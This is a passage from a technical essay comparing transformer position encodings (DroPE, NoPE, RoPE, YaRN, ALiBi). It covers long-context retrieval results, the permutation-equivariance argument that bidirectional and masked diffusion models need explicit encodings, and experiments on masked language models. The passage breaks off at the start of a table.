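The paper's method, DroPE, trains a model with RoPE, removes the encoding from every layer and then continues training briefly at the original context length. The main test used models with 494 million parameters, trained for 16,000 steps of about a million tokens each, on sequences of 1,024 tokens. All four training runs had the same total budget:

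| Position encoding during training | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| None throughout | 23.77 |
| RoPE for 8,000 steps, then none | 22.42 |
| RoPE for 14,000 steps, then none | 21.73 |
| RoPE throughout | 21.72 |

A model trained with NoPE from the start ends 0.09 nats behind one trained with RoPE. Removing RoPE for the last 2,000 steps makes the model almost no worse. But that final phase used a new learning-rate schedule with a peak of 0.001, over three times that of the main run, so the two best models differ in more than their encodings.

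The run that dropped RoPE halfway is hard to reconcile with the theory that NoPE's only handicap is a slow start. Under that theory, a model that had already learned its attention patterns with RoPE should have trained normally after the switch, but this one finished 0.03 nats behind despite having 8,000 steps left to adapt. Either NoPE training remains less efficient after the early phase, or the switch itself raises the loss by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

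The researchers then used DroPE to convert existing models. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM had been trained on 600 billion tokens, and DroPE restored over 95 per cent of its benchmark performance with less than 5 billion more. After the longest retraining, on about 120 billion tokens, the converted model slightly outperformed the original, possibly because the extra training used educational web text. They also converted SmolLM-1.7B and Llama2-7B, using 20 billion tokens each.

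Removing RoPE was meant to let the models handle longer texts. RoPE's slowest rotations never complete a full turn within the training context, so longer texts produce angles that the model hasn't seen. Methods such as RoPE-NTK and YaRN slow these rotations to keep the angles within the range seen in training. According to the paper, this disturbs the heads that attend to content far back in the text, because they rely on the slow rotations. In its tests, YaRN kept perplexity steady on longer texts but did only about as well as cutting the text to the training length, and it failed to retrieve information from further back.

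To test retrieval, the researchers hid four seven-digit numbers, each with a short label, in text from Paul Graham's essays. The texts were twice as long as those in training. The table gives success rates in per cent for the models trained from scratch:

| Model | Numbers for several labels | Number for one label | All numbers under one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with RoPE-NTK | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
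| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE performs best in every column. NoPE from the start has worse perplexity than the RoPE variants but beats all of them in two of the three columns. In the simpler version with one hidden number, DroPE with SmolLM succeeded 52 per cent of the time at eight times the training length, compared with 12 per cent for YaRN.

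DroPE's lead over YaRN is much smaller on a wider set of tasks. SmolLM averaged 30.5 with DroPE and 19.9 with YaRN on the hidden-number test and four selected tasks from LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. Over the whole of LongBench, the scores were 13.8 and 13.1. The paper calls the extension to long texts zero-shot because it involves no training on them, but the researchers did tune one number at the target length, a factor that multiplies all the attention scores.

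Both sides can cite DroPE as evidence. Defenders of the mask can cite the finished model, which has no position encoding but predicts as well as its RoPE counterpart and retrieves better from long texts. The mask gives this model enough information about position once it has the right weights. Opponents can reply that the model acquired most of those weights with RoPE, and that NoPE did clearly worse on the same training budget. Both sides are right about the experiment, so any disagreement would have to be about whether NoPE catches up when it trains for longer.

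There are signs that NoPE's deficit shrinks with more training. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* trained a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens and compared it with a RoPE model of the same design. Within the training length, perplexity on books was 14.6 for NoPE and 14.5 for RoPE, and average accuracy on seven commonsense benchmarks was 46.2 per cent for NoPE and 46.1 per cent for RoPE. NoPE's deficit was 0.09 nats after 16 billion tokens in the DroPE experiment, about 0.02 after 30 billion in Kazemnejad and colleagues' models, and under 0.01 here. The three studies differ in model size, data and learning rate, so the trend is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if NoPE were slow to learn rather than limited in what it can learn.

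### The context length at which NoPE models fail

The same 1.1-billion-parameter NoPE model was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and kept working up to about 2,400. That is 20 per cent beyond its training length, compared with 10 per cent for RoPE, and its predictions collapsed on longer sequences.

The researchers blame attention that spreads over too many tokens. They measured the entropy of each head's weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it attends to many about equally. Average entropy began to climb steeply at the same length as perplexity. Longer texts could have this effect because every added token takes some of the weight. Suppose, for example, that one key scores 8 points above all the others, which tie. Among 2,048 tokens it gets a weight of $e^8/(e^8 + 2047)$, or 0.59. Among 4,096 it gets only 0.42 with the same advantage in score.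 Multiplying all the scores by 1.2 raises the advantage to 9.6 points and the weight among 4,096 tokens to 0.78.

That is the remedy the paper tried, first with one factor for the whole model and then with a separate factor for each of its 704 heads. The researchers left the other parameters alone and fitted the 704 factors on a small amount of longer text. Perplexity on books was:

| Model | 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K |
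|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 14.5 | 491.4 | 488.5 | 599.5 |
| NoPE | 14.6 | 326.9 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 513.7 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.5 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 45.3 | 224.1 |
| NoPE, one factor per head, tuned for 18K | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 30.4 |
| RoPE with YaRN, no further training | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 |

A factor of 1.2 nearly restores the model's performance at twice its training length. Larger factors help at longer lengths but worsen predictions on short texts, because a single factor makes heads that normally attend broadly focus too narrowly. Giving each head its own factor reduces this damage. Heads that were already concentrated generally needed larger factors than other heads in the same layer.

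The intervention's success is good evidence that spread-out attention contributes to NoPE's failure. The spreading is probably not the whole explanation, since the dilution calculated above is gradual and the collapse is abrupt. In RoPE models, entropy also jumps where perplexity does, but multiplying the scores didn't move the point of failure, so the spreading there looks more like a consequence of the unfamiliar rotations.

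Defenders of the mask can reply that explicit encodings don't prevent this kind of failure either. The plain RoPE model failed sooner than NoPE. Two public models trained with ALiBi also failed on longer texts, though less badly than NoPE at 4K tokens. Between 2K and 4K, BLOOM's perplexity rose from 27.7 to 158.0 and MPT's from 10.6 to 103.6. NoPE also found a five-digit number hidden in texts up to twice its training length, while RoPE failed as soon as the text exceeded its training length. YaRN has by far the best perplexity in the table, but if it works by ignoring distant text, as the DroPE experiments suggest, its perplexity overstates how well it handles long contexts. NoPE's remedy has a similar weakness. On LongBench, the model with separate factors didn't benefit from additional text, scoring 18.5 with a 4K context and 17.0 with 18K.

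### RoPE in some layers only

Several recent models use explicit position encodings in some layers and only the causal mask in others. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes comparisons of model architectures, writes that SmolLM3 omits RoPE in every fourth layer. Tiny Aya uses RoPE in its sliding-window layers, where each position attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, and no position encoding in its global layers, where each position can attend to all the preceding text. Arcee Trinity follows a similar pattern.

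This arrangement lets RoPE mark order over short distances, where the angles stay within the trained range, while the NoPE layers attend to the full text without rotations that could fall outside that range. Raschka reports that Kimi Linear's developers left RoPE out of its global layers so that they wouldn't have to readjust it for longer contexts and could run those layers in a more efficient form, in which all heads share the same keys and values.

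Critics of the mask can point out that most of these developers kept an explicit encoding somewhere in the model. Kimi K3 dropped RoPE altogether, but its KDA layers are recurrent, which gives them another way to register order. Defenders can reply that the layers that attend to the most text are the ones without explicit encodings. A mixed design also doesn't guarantee better retrieval. In the DroPE experiments, a model that combined RoPE, NoPE and sliding windows scored 5.2, 25.6 and 20.6 on the three hidden-number tests, below the pure NoPE model on each.

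### How local layers pass position to global NoPE layers

It was unclear how a global NoPE layer in such a model knows which tokens are near. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, propose that the sliding-window layers leave a trace of distance in the residual stream. Take a layer with a window of $w$ tokens, and suppose that it weights them equally and that the values at different positions are unrelated, which is roughly the situation before training. Its output at each position is the average of the last $w$ values. Two outputs $d$ positions apart have $w - d$ of these values in common, so they resemble each other more when they are closer. Measured by the cosine of the angle between them, their similarity is

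$$c_{\text{window}}(d) = 1 - \frac{d}{w}, \qquad c_{\text{global}}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{i - d + 1}{i + 1}}.$$

The first formula holds until the windows no longer overlap, after which the similarity is zero. The second is for a global NoPE layer, which averages everything up to position $i$, counting from 0. For a window of 128 tokens, they give:

| Distance $d$ | Window of 128 | Global, position 1,000 | Global, position 8,000 |
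|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.922 | 0.995 | 0.9994 |
| 100 | 0.219 | 0.949 | 0.994 |

With the full causal mask, a token 10 places back is hard to tell apart from one 100 places back at position 8,000, whereas with a sliding window the two look very different however long the text is. That difficulty would fit Haviv and colleagues' finding that NoPE fell further behind ALiBi as sequences grew.

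A later global NoPE layer can turn this similarity into a preference for recent tokens if its query and key matrices give higher scores to similar vectors. The effect resembles ALiBi's penalty, except that the model has to learn it. KDA layers can produce a similar pattern. If an old value's contribution shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, the similarity at distance $d$ is about $\lambda^d$, which again doesn't depend on the length of the text.

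Dawes and colleagues tested this account in models with 120 and 350 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens with windows of 64 to 4,096. Half the layers were global NoPE layers. The residual stream showed the predicted similarity between neighbours before any training, and the similarity grew during training. The global layers' attention scores barely favoured recent tokens at first, but began to do so early in training. Both effects also appeared with randomly chosen tokens, though the second was less consistent, so they don't arise only because nearby words in real text tend to be related. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Puvvada and colleagues, whose probes recovered absolute position from purely global NoPE models but not from mixed ones. Mixed models may therefore track distance without tracking absolute position.

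Smaller windows gave lower loss, even though they use less computation. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't isolate the effect of the recency signal, and they haven't established how the signal relates to performance on longer texts. The formulas describe attention before training, and a trained NoPE head need not average everything equally. SmolLM retrieved information at over 16,000 tokens after DroPE, so a full causal mask can support useful attention over long distances.

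Some models in the study had no RoPE in any layer. They learned well with small windows but failed to learn language effectively with large ones. The small-window result supports the case for the mask, because a sliding window is itself a mask. Masks alone can apparently give a model a lasting signal of distance, provided that some of them are narrow. The failures with large windows are harder to interpret, because wide attention without encodings doesn't always prevent learning. The 1.1-billion-parameter NoPE model had no windows and still matched RoPE within its training length of 2,048 tokens. The longer training sequences used for the windowed models may explain their failures, but the two studies also differ in model size, data and architecture.

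## The case that bidirectional models need explicit position encodings

A bidirectional transformer has no causal mask from which to recover word order, so without position encodings its predictions can't depend on the order of the words, no matter how many layers it has or how long it trains. Because a short proof establishes this, experiments are useful mainly for measuring how much worse the model performs without word order.

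### Why more layers do not help

The "dog bites man" head showed permutation equivariance for one set of numbers. For the general case, let $X$ hold one token vector per row and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the rows, so that $P^\top P = I$. The attention scores are $S(X) = XW_q (XW_k)^\top/\sqrt{d}$. Reordering the tokens gives

$$S(PX) = PXW_q\,(XW_k)^\top P^\top/\sqrt{d} = P\,S(X)\,P^\top,$$

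which contains the same scores with rows and columns reordered. The softmax works on each row separately and treats its entries alike, so the weights obey the same rule, $A(PX) = P A(X) P^\top$. The output of the head is then

$$A(PX)\,PX\,W_v = P A(X)\, P^\top P\, X W_v = P\,A(X) X W_v.$$

Everything else in the layer (the feed-forward network, normalisation and the addition to the residual stream) acts on each position separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after. A whole layer therefore satisfies $f(PX) = P f(X)$. For two layers,

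$$f_2(f_1(PX)) = f_2(P f_1(X)) = P f_2(f_1(X)),$$

and each further layer repeats the step. A causal mask breaks the argument at the scores. It adds a matrix $M$ with −∞ above the diagonal, and the proof would need $P M P^\top = M$, which holds only if $P$ leaves every token where it was. In a causal model, the first layer creates differences that a second can exploit. Bidirectional layers never create any.

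Lin and Barcelo describe this limit in terms of formal languages. A bidirectional network without position encodings accepts a string only if it accepts every reordering of it. It could check that a text has as many opening brackets as closing ones, but it can't distinguish "()" from ")(".

Word order is also the only information a bidirectional model must lose when it has no position encodings. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proves that, on bounded inputs of a fixed length, transformers without encodings can approximate any continuous permutation-equivariant function, and that adding encodings at the input lets them approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function. A large enough model without encodings could therefore, in principle, make the best possible use of which words are present.

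### The context becomes a bag of words

Consider one hidden word and reorder all the others. The hidden word stays where it is, and by equivariance its prediction stays the same too. Suppose that a corpus consists of "dog bites man who screams" in 90 per cent of cases and "man bites dog who yelps" in the other 10 per cent. With the last word hidden, the visible words are "dog", "bites", "man" and "who" in both texts. A model with positions predicts the last word perfectly. A model without them can do no better than 90 per cent for "screams" and 10 per cent for "yelps", which costs

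$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.325 \text{ nats}.$$

Wibisono and Wang (2023), in *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts*, work out what a single attention head does with its context. They simplify the layer by making its feed-forward part linear. If the position vectors in their formula are zero, the score of candidate word $k$ at a hidden position is

$$\text{score}_k = g_k + \frac{\sum_j \theta(x_j)\, s_k(x_j)}{\sum_j \theta(x_j)},$$

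where $s_k(x_j)$ measures how strongly the word $x_j$ suggests $k$, and $\theta(x_j)$ is a weight that depends only on what that word is. The constant $g_k$ comes from the [MASK] token itself. This is close to CBOW, the "continuous bag of words" model of 2013, which averages the contributions of the words around a gap. CBOW at least ignores words outside a fixed window. Attention without encodings can't tell a neighbouring word from one at the far end of the text.

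Without position encodings, additional layers in a bidirectional model can detect combinations of words, such as "New" and "York", but not their order. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) compares masked language models without position embeddings to "heavily overparameterised bags-of-words".

### Every [MASK] token gets the same prediction

Equivariance also means that the model gives the same output for every hidden word in a text. The hidden words all enter the network as the same [MASK] vector, so swapping two of them leaves the input unchanged ($PX = X$). Since $f(PX) = P f(X)$, swapping their outputs must also change nothing, so the two outputs are equal. The same is true of any repeated word; for example, both occurrences of "the" in "the dog chased the cat" have identical vectors in every layer. This matters more for [MASK] tokens, because they usually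 stand for different words.

Suppose that the best predictions for $k$ hidden words, given the visible ones, are the distributions $p_1, \ldots, p_k$. A model that has to use one distribution for all of them does best with their average, $\bar{p}$. With $H$ for entropy, the extra loss per hidden word is

$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i) \;\le\; \ln k.$$

The extra loss is zero for a single hidden word. It reaches $\ln k$ when each gap calls for a different word with certainty.

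Take a simpler corpus, in which 90 per cent of texts are "dog bites man" and 10 per cent are "man bites dog". The lowest possible loss per hidden word is:

| Text given to the model | With positions, nats | Without positions, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Any one word hidden | 0 | 0 |
| [MASK] bites [MASK] | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| dog [MASK] [MASK] | 0 | 0.693 |
| [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] | 0.217 | 1.099 |

If only one word is missing, the other two identify it, so order is unnecessary. With both nouns hidden, a model with positions predicts "dog" with probability 0.9 in the first place and 0.1 in the last. A model without positions predicts the average, 0.5, in both places, for a loss of $\ln 2$. In the third row, a model without positions can identify the missing words as "bites" and "man" but not which goes where. With everything hidden, a model with positions always gets the middle word right, so its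 average loss is (0.325 + 0 + 0.325)/3. A model without positions gives each word a probability of one third, for a loss of $\ln 3$.

In this corpus, the disadvantage of having no position encodings grows as more words are hidden. *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) reports the same trend in trained models. Masked diffusion models are more vulnerable to this problem than BERT because they train at every masking rate and start generating from fully hidden text.

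### Generating text by diffusion without positions

Suppose a masked diffusion model without position encodings has learned the dog-and-man corpus as well as it can. It starts from three [MASK] tokens and reveals one word at a time. At the first step, each word has probability 1/3, whichever position the sampler picks. If the first word revealed is "bites", "dog" and "man" each have probability 1/2 at both remaining positions, and the last word is then certain. Each ordering of the three words therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6.

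All six orders are therefore equally frequent. "Dog bites man" makes up 90 per cent of the corpus but only about 17 per cent of the output, and two thirds of the output consists of orders that never occur in the corpus, such as "bites man dog". Every output still contains the right three words. The average loss for a whole text is $\ln 6$, or 1.79 nats, compared with 0.325 for an ideal model with positions. In general, an ideal model of this kind generates the words of a plausible text in random order. Statisticians call such a distribution exchangeable, which means that every reordering of a text has the same probability.

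Revealing several words at once makes things worse, because the sampler draws each one independently from the same distribution. If it fills all three positions at once, at least one word repeats in 21 of the 27 equally likely results, or 78 per cent. A sampler that always takes the most probable word would put the same word in every gap, unless it broke ties at random.

Position encodings don't eliminate these errors. An ideal model that has them but reveals all three words together still produces "dog bites dog" or "man bites man" 18 per cent of the time, because it draws the two nouns independently. Kuleshov and colleagues give "she sell" as an example of the same fault in real diffusion models. These models reduce it by keeping their most confident predictions and leaving the rest for later steps. Without position encodings, a model can't choose which predictions to keep this way, because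 every gap has exactly the same confidence. Remasking, which hides some of the revealed words again, could remove a duplicate "dog" in such a model but couldn't repair "bites man dog", where each word has the same internal vector as in "dog bites man".

Repetition in a diffusion model's output is weak evidence about its position encoding, because models that use RoPE can also repeat tokens. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) describes this in diffusion models that handle both images and text. The internal vectors of these models' [MASK] tokens drift towards the average over the whole vocabulary, especially when generation uses few steps.

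### Masked models trained without encodings

Haviv and colleagues tested bidirectional attention alongside their causal models. They trained the architecture of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, to fill in hidden tokens in 128-token sequences from the Pile. Training lasted 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each, four times as many tokens as they used to train their causal models on the same corpus.

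| Encoding | Perplexity on hidden tokens | Loss, nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 147.18 | 4.99 |
| Learned | 4.06 | 1.40 |
| Sinusoidal | 4.07 | 1.40 |
| ALiBi | 4.00 | 1.39 |

Omitting position encodings raised the loss of Haviv and colleagues' bidirectional model by 3.6 nats. In their causal model with 1.3 billion parameters, the increase was 0.004 nats relative to learned encodings. The two models also have different training objectives, but that alone is unlikely to explain such different increases, so the attention pattern probably contributes. Haviv and colleagues had predicted that the bidirectional model would fail without encodings because it has no causal mask.

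The choice among encodings makes little difference in this test, though ALiBi comes out slightly ahead. Haviv and colleagues don't describe how they adapted ALiBi to bidirectional attention. If it penalises distance equally in both directions, it can't distinguish a text from its reversal, because reversing a text preserves every distance. The model would still make identical predictions at the two ends of "[MASK] bites [MASK]". ALiBi could still do well overall because complete reversal is the only reordering that preserves all the distances, so the model only has to choose between two orders. Ordinary English usually shows which one is right, since "of the" is common and "the of" is not. A special token at the start of the text would also show the direction.

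### Bag-of-words optimum or failed training

A perplexity of 147 could be the best any model can do with a bag of words, or it could be the result of failed training. Haviv and colleagues write that bidirectional models "fail to converge" without position information, but they report only the final perplexity, which is consistent with either explanation.

If Haviv and colleagues hid 15 per cent of the tokens, as BERT does, each sequence had about 19 hidden tokens, and identical predictions could account for at most $\ln 19$, or 2.9 nats, of the 3.6-nat gap. The remaining 0.6 nats or more must come from losing the order of the visible words or from incomplete training. Losing the order of over a hundred visible words could easily raise the loss by that much, so the gap is compatible with a well-trained bag-of-words model.

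*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports a perplexity of 354.0 for the smaller RoBERTa-base without position embeddings and 4.3 with them, and describes the model without them as a bag-of-words model. The scores in the two studies differ by only 0.06 nats with encodings but by 0.88 without them. Longer inputs could explain the larger gap. RoBERTa's usual 512 tokens would include about 77 hidden ones, and making the same prediction for 77 words can raise the loss by up to 1.4 nats compared with making the same prediction for 19. The larger model may also have trained better.

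Training can fail at such levels. In *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, the NoPE language model with 124 million parameters reached a perplexity of 250.63, while the RoPE model of the same size reached 18.95. At 350 million parameters, NoPE reached 20.15 and RoPE 15.16. Equivariance can't explain the smaller NoPE model's result, since it would have limited the larger one too. The smaller model must have failed to learn something that its design permits.

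*Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* (2021) also reports that a RoBERTa-base model without position embeddings "does not converge". A variant in which position numbers restarted at 1 in every sentence got stuck at a training loss of about 4.3. The paper calls this surprising and treats it as another failure to converge, but equivariance could explain it. Tsai and colleagues describe unmasked attention as an operation on a set, where a position encoding turns each word into a pair of word and position. When numbering restarts with each sentence, the fifth words of two sentences have the same number. Exchanging them gives the same set of pairs, so the model can't tell which sentence either belongs to. Hidden words with the same number also receive identical predictions. Some of the high loss may therefore remain however well the model is trained.

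Fine-tuning results suggest poor training. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) trained RoBERTa models without position embeddings and then fine-tuned them on language-understanding tasks. On most tasks, they did about as well as a model that started from random parameters. A model that had learned which words tend to occur together should have done somewhat better. However, the models still couldn't register word order during fine-tuning, which could have cancelled the benefit of whatever they had learned.

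A cleaner test would train a second model *with* positions on completely shuffled text. Shuffling makes every missing word equally likely to fill every gap, so the lowest possible loss is the same as for a model without positions on ordinary text. If the shuffled-text model did clearly better, that would show the model without positions had trained badly. Existing shuffled models come close to providing this test. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* reports that models without position embeddings fall considerably further behind normal models than shuffled ones do. But it also finds that the shuffled models still contain information about word order, which may explain their advantage better than a difference in training quality.

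It remains uncertain how much of the 3.6 nats is unavoidable. The case for explicit encodings doesn't depend on the answer, because even perfect training couldn't recover the order.

### RoPE and a sequence of only [MASK] tokens

An explicit encoding doesn't always let a model make different predictions for different masked words. The result for repeated tokens such as "dog dog dog" also holds without a causal mask, so a bidirectional model whose only position signal is RoPE predicts the same distribution at every position when every input token is [MASK].

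Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) had already used this fact in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* to show that relative encodings inside the softmax limit what a transformer can compute. Their target function returns $2M$ at the first position and 0 at all the others, and no constant output brings the total error below $M$. $M$ can be arbitrarily large, so the error has no upper limit, and extra layers, heads or width don't help. The result again doesn't apply to absolute encodings. Luo and colleagues also propose multiplying the attention weights by learned factors that depend on distance, so that the rows no longer sum to 1. This method solved two synthetic tasks on which the other methods they tried failed, including one that involved identifying positions.

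In the dog-and-man corpus, a RoPE-only model given three [MASK] tokens has the same loss as a model without positions, 1.099 nats. The sampler first puts a random word in a random place, which gives nine equally likely outcomes. Four of them, such as "bites" in first place, fit no text in the corpus. After the other five, the RoPE model makes different predictions for the remaining positions, because they lie at different distances or in different directions from the revealed word. Overall, it produces "dog bites man" in 32 per cent of attempts and "man bites dog" in 23 per cent, a ratio that differs from the one in the corpus.

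The damage is smaller in a long text than in a three-word one. The model can usually build a sentence around one common word in an arbitrary place, and revealing that word breaks the tie unless the sampler reveals several words in its first step. Fully hidden inputs are also rare in training. If the masking rate is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a text of $L$ tokens is fully hidden with probability $1/(L + 1)$, or about one in a thousand for 1,024 tokens. These inputs therefore have little effect on average loss, but generation without a prompt always starts from one.

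In practice, models seldom have to generate from [MASK] tokens alone. A chatbot sees the user's prompt, so each hidden token in the answer lies at a different distance from visible words. A single BOS token can have the same effect, provided that something makes attention depend on position. Suppose that a layer sees a BOS token followed by three [MASK] tokens and that all its scores are equal before any encoding. The share of attention that BOS receives is:

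| Attention | First [MASK] | Second [MASK] | Third [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, no encoding | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Bidirectional, no encoding | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bidirectional, ALiBi with slope 1/4 in both directions | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The causal mask makes the share of attention that tokens give to BOS fall from left to right, and a distance penalty has a similar effect. RoPE can also vary this share, by an amount that depends on the learned queries and keys. Without a causal mask or a position encoding, every [MASK] token gives BOS the same weight, so a BOS token doesn't help a bidirectional NoPE model distinguish positions as it does a causal one.

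Some diffusion models, such as Google's Gemma Diffusion, start from random words instead of an all-[MASK] state and replace them step by step. Kuleshov and colleagues describe this approach, called uniform-state diffusion, as the most popular alternative to masking. Different starting words have different vectors, so the model can use RoPE to distinguish their positions from the first step. Without any position encoding, such a model would still treat its input as a bag of words, because the equivariance proof holds for any tokens.

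### The missing experiment on masked diffusion

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a masked diffusion model without a position encoding. In *MDLMPE*, Ling, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe RoPE as the mainstream choice for these models and compare it with other encodings, but they don't test a model that has none. They trained 100-million-parameter versions of two diffusion designs, LLaDA and DREAM. On held-out text from the training corpus, the LLaDA version reached a perplexity of 27.08 with RoPE and 26.41 with ALiBi, and the DREAM version reached 52.37 with RoPE and 52.64 with ALiBi. The choice between encodings made little difference, as in Haviv and colleagues' masked models.

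The paper's own encoding, MDLMPE, keeps RoPE and adds a signal that describes which tokens near each position are visible. It lowered the two perplexities to 26.13 and 52.29. The signal is a weighted sum over the visible tokens. When no tokens are visible, the sum is zero at every position, and the model adds the same learned constant to every [MASK] vector. MDLMPE therefore doesn't distinguish the positions in a fully hidden text either.

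The claim that masked diffusion models need explicit position encodings rests on the equivariance proof and on results from masked language models. The proof applies to any diffusion model with full bidirectional attention, because it doesn't depend on the training objective. The size of the penalty for omitting encodings is harder to predict from masked language models, because diffusion models also train on texts with almost everything hidden, where word order can affect the loss much more.

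The proof only partly covers block diffusion, whose attention is causal between blocks and bidirectional within them. Without position encodings, such a model could recover the order of the blocks from the mask, but not the order of the tokens within each block. Kuleshov and colleagues list default block sizes of 16 tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion and 32 for LLaDA.

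## Whether the missing mask or the training task causes the bag-of-words behaviour

Equivariance prevents a bidirectional NoPE model from detecting word order whatever its task, but how much this harms performance depends on the task. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* points out that such a model fails on any task whose expected loss changes when the tokens are reordered, and the loss changes far more on some tasks than on others.

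Without position encodings, Haviv and colleagues' masked model did 3.6 nats worse, while their causal models did only slightly worse. They attributed the difference to the causal mask. But the two kinds of model also had different training objectives, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the mask from that of the objective. A rival explanation is that much of the difference comes from the training task, because filling in many hidden words takes more position information than predicting one word at a time.

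### Why the task might be to blame

Suppose that only one word is missing from a text. Write $Y$ for the missing word, $O$ for the rest of the text in order, including the gap, and $U$ for the same words as an unordered bag. The lowest possible loss is $H(Y \mid O)$ with order and $H(Y \mid U)$ without it, and the difference has an upper limit:

$$H(Y \mid U) - H(Y \mid O) = I(Y; O \mid U) \le H(O \mid U).$$

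The term on the right is the uncertainty about word order that remains once the words are known. If the words of a sentence nearly determine their order, a model that isn't given the order loses almost no information.

The words in an English sentence often determine their order well enough for practical purposes. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to search for the most probable arrangement of a bag of words. Randomly reordering the words lowered scores on nearly all the tasks in GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, but the drop was small or absent when the language model first reordered the shuffled words. GLUE is a lenient test of word order, however, because an ordering error lowers the score only if it changes the answer to the task.

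Hiding more words leaves fewer clues to the arrangement, so ignoring order harms prediction more, as it did in the dog-and-man corpus. Because the architecture stays the same, this is the best argument that the training task, rather than the missing mask, causes the bag-of-words behaviour.

### An artificial language with known probabilities

In *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau tested this idea on an artificial language, because nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences. The artificial language's grammar is a set of rules that expand phrases into words, and each rule has a fixed probability. The language has 1,261 words, and its sentences average 12.5 words.

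The researchers listed sentences with their probabilities until the total passed 0.75. For the ordered distribution, $p_o$, they hid words in each sentence and added up the probabilities of the completions that fit the same visible words in the same places. For the unordered distribution, $p_u$, they first sorted each context alphabetically, so that contexts with the same words merged. "Dog bites [MASK]" and "[MASK] bites dog", for instance, would count as one context. They then measured the divergence between the two,

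$$D_{KL}(p_o, p_u) = \sum_{x,\,y} p_o(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{p_o(y \mid x)}{p_u(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is a context and $y$ a completion. The divergence was low with one hidden word and grew as they hid more.

They also trained small BERT models with three layers on 100,000 sentences, with and without learned position vectors. The model with positions stayed close to the ordered distribution however many words were missing. The NoPE model matched the unordered distribution instead, and its predictions moved away from the ordered one as masking increased. Its perplexity on hidden words rose much faster:

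| Hidden words | With positions | NoPE | Difference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.12 | 20.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 17.06 | 41.93 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 17.60 | 55.45 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 19.02 | 70.64 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 20.24 | 93.58 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 20.37 | 107.46 | 1.66 |

The difference between the models grew by 1.38 nats as the number of hidden words rose from one to six. Having to make the same prediction for every gap could account for most of this growth, since it can raise the loss by up to $\ln 6$, or 1.79 nats, when six words are hidden.

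The close match with $p_u$ also suggests that, at least in this small language, the NoPE model's high loss does not come from failed training, because the model came close to the best loss that a bag of words allows.

The two models differ by 0.29 nats with one hidden word, which isn't negligible, although Lasri and colleagues describe their performance as similar. They say perplexity doesn't match their divergences because it counts only the word that actually occurred. But over many sentences, the average loss on actual words approaches the cross-entropy with the true distribution, so this can't be the full explanation. The sentences they listed also leave out nearly a quarter of the total probability, and order may matter more in the missing ones.

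Based on these results, they object to comparing perplexities across training objectives. They argue that a causal model's task might be just as easy without position information, because the model predicts one token at a time. They say a fair comparison would have both kinds of model predict similar numbers of tokens.

The objection is valid for the size of Haviv and colleagues' 3.6-nat penalty, which depends partly on how many words they hid, but it doesn't explain why causal NoPE models do so well. Predicting the next token differs from filling one gap in an otherwise complete sentence because the model can't see any of the later tokens. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) applies equivariance to next-token prediction and concludes that a model with unmasked attention and no position encodings would be no better at using the order of earlier tokens than a single-layer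 causal model.

The same paper trained a six-layer causal model to add three-digit numbers, and it was nearly perfect both with and without encodings. An unmasked NoPE model couldn't distinguish 123 + 456 from 321 + 456. The task requires order information even though the model predicts one token at a time, so without encodings the mask must supply it. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* likewise argues that unmasked attention could not have reproduced Haviv and colleagues' causal results. Both papers base their claims about unmasked models on equivariance, and neither reports a comparison of language models trained with and without the causal mask.

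### Pretraining on shuffled text

Other evidence suggests that models can learn useful things from masked language modelling with little help from word order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia after shuffling each sentence so that no word kept its place. They left the position vectors in the model and fine-tuned it on normal text. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three tasks: recognising duplicate questions (QQP), judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (MNLI), and recognising paraphrases among pairs with mostly the same words (PAWS).

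| Pretraining | QQP | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
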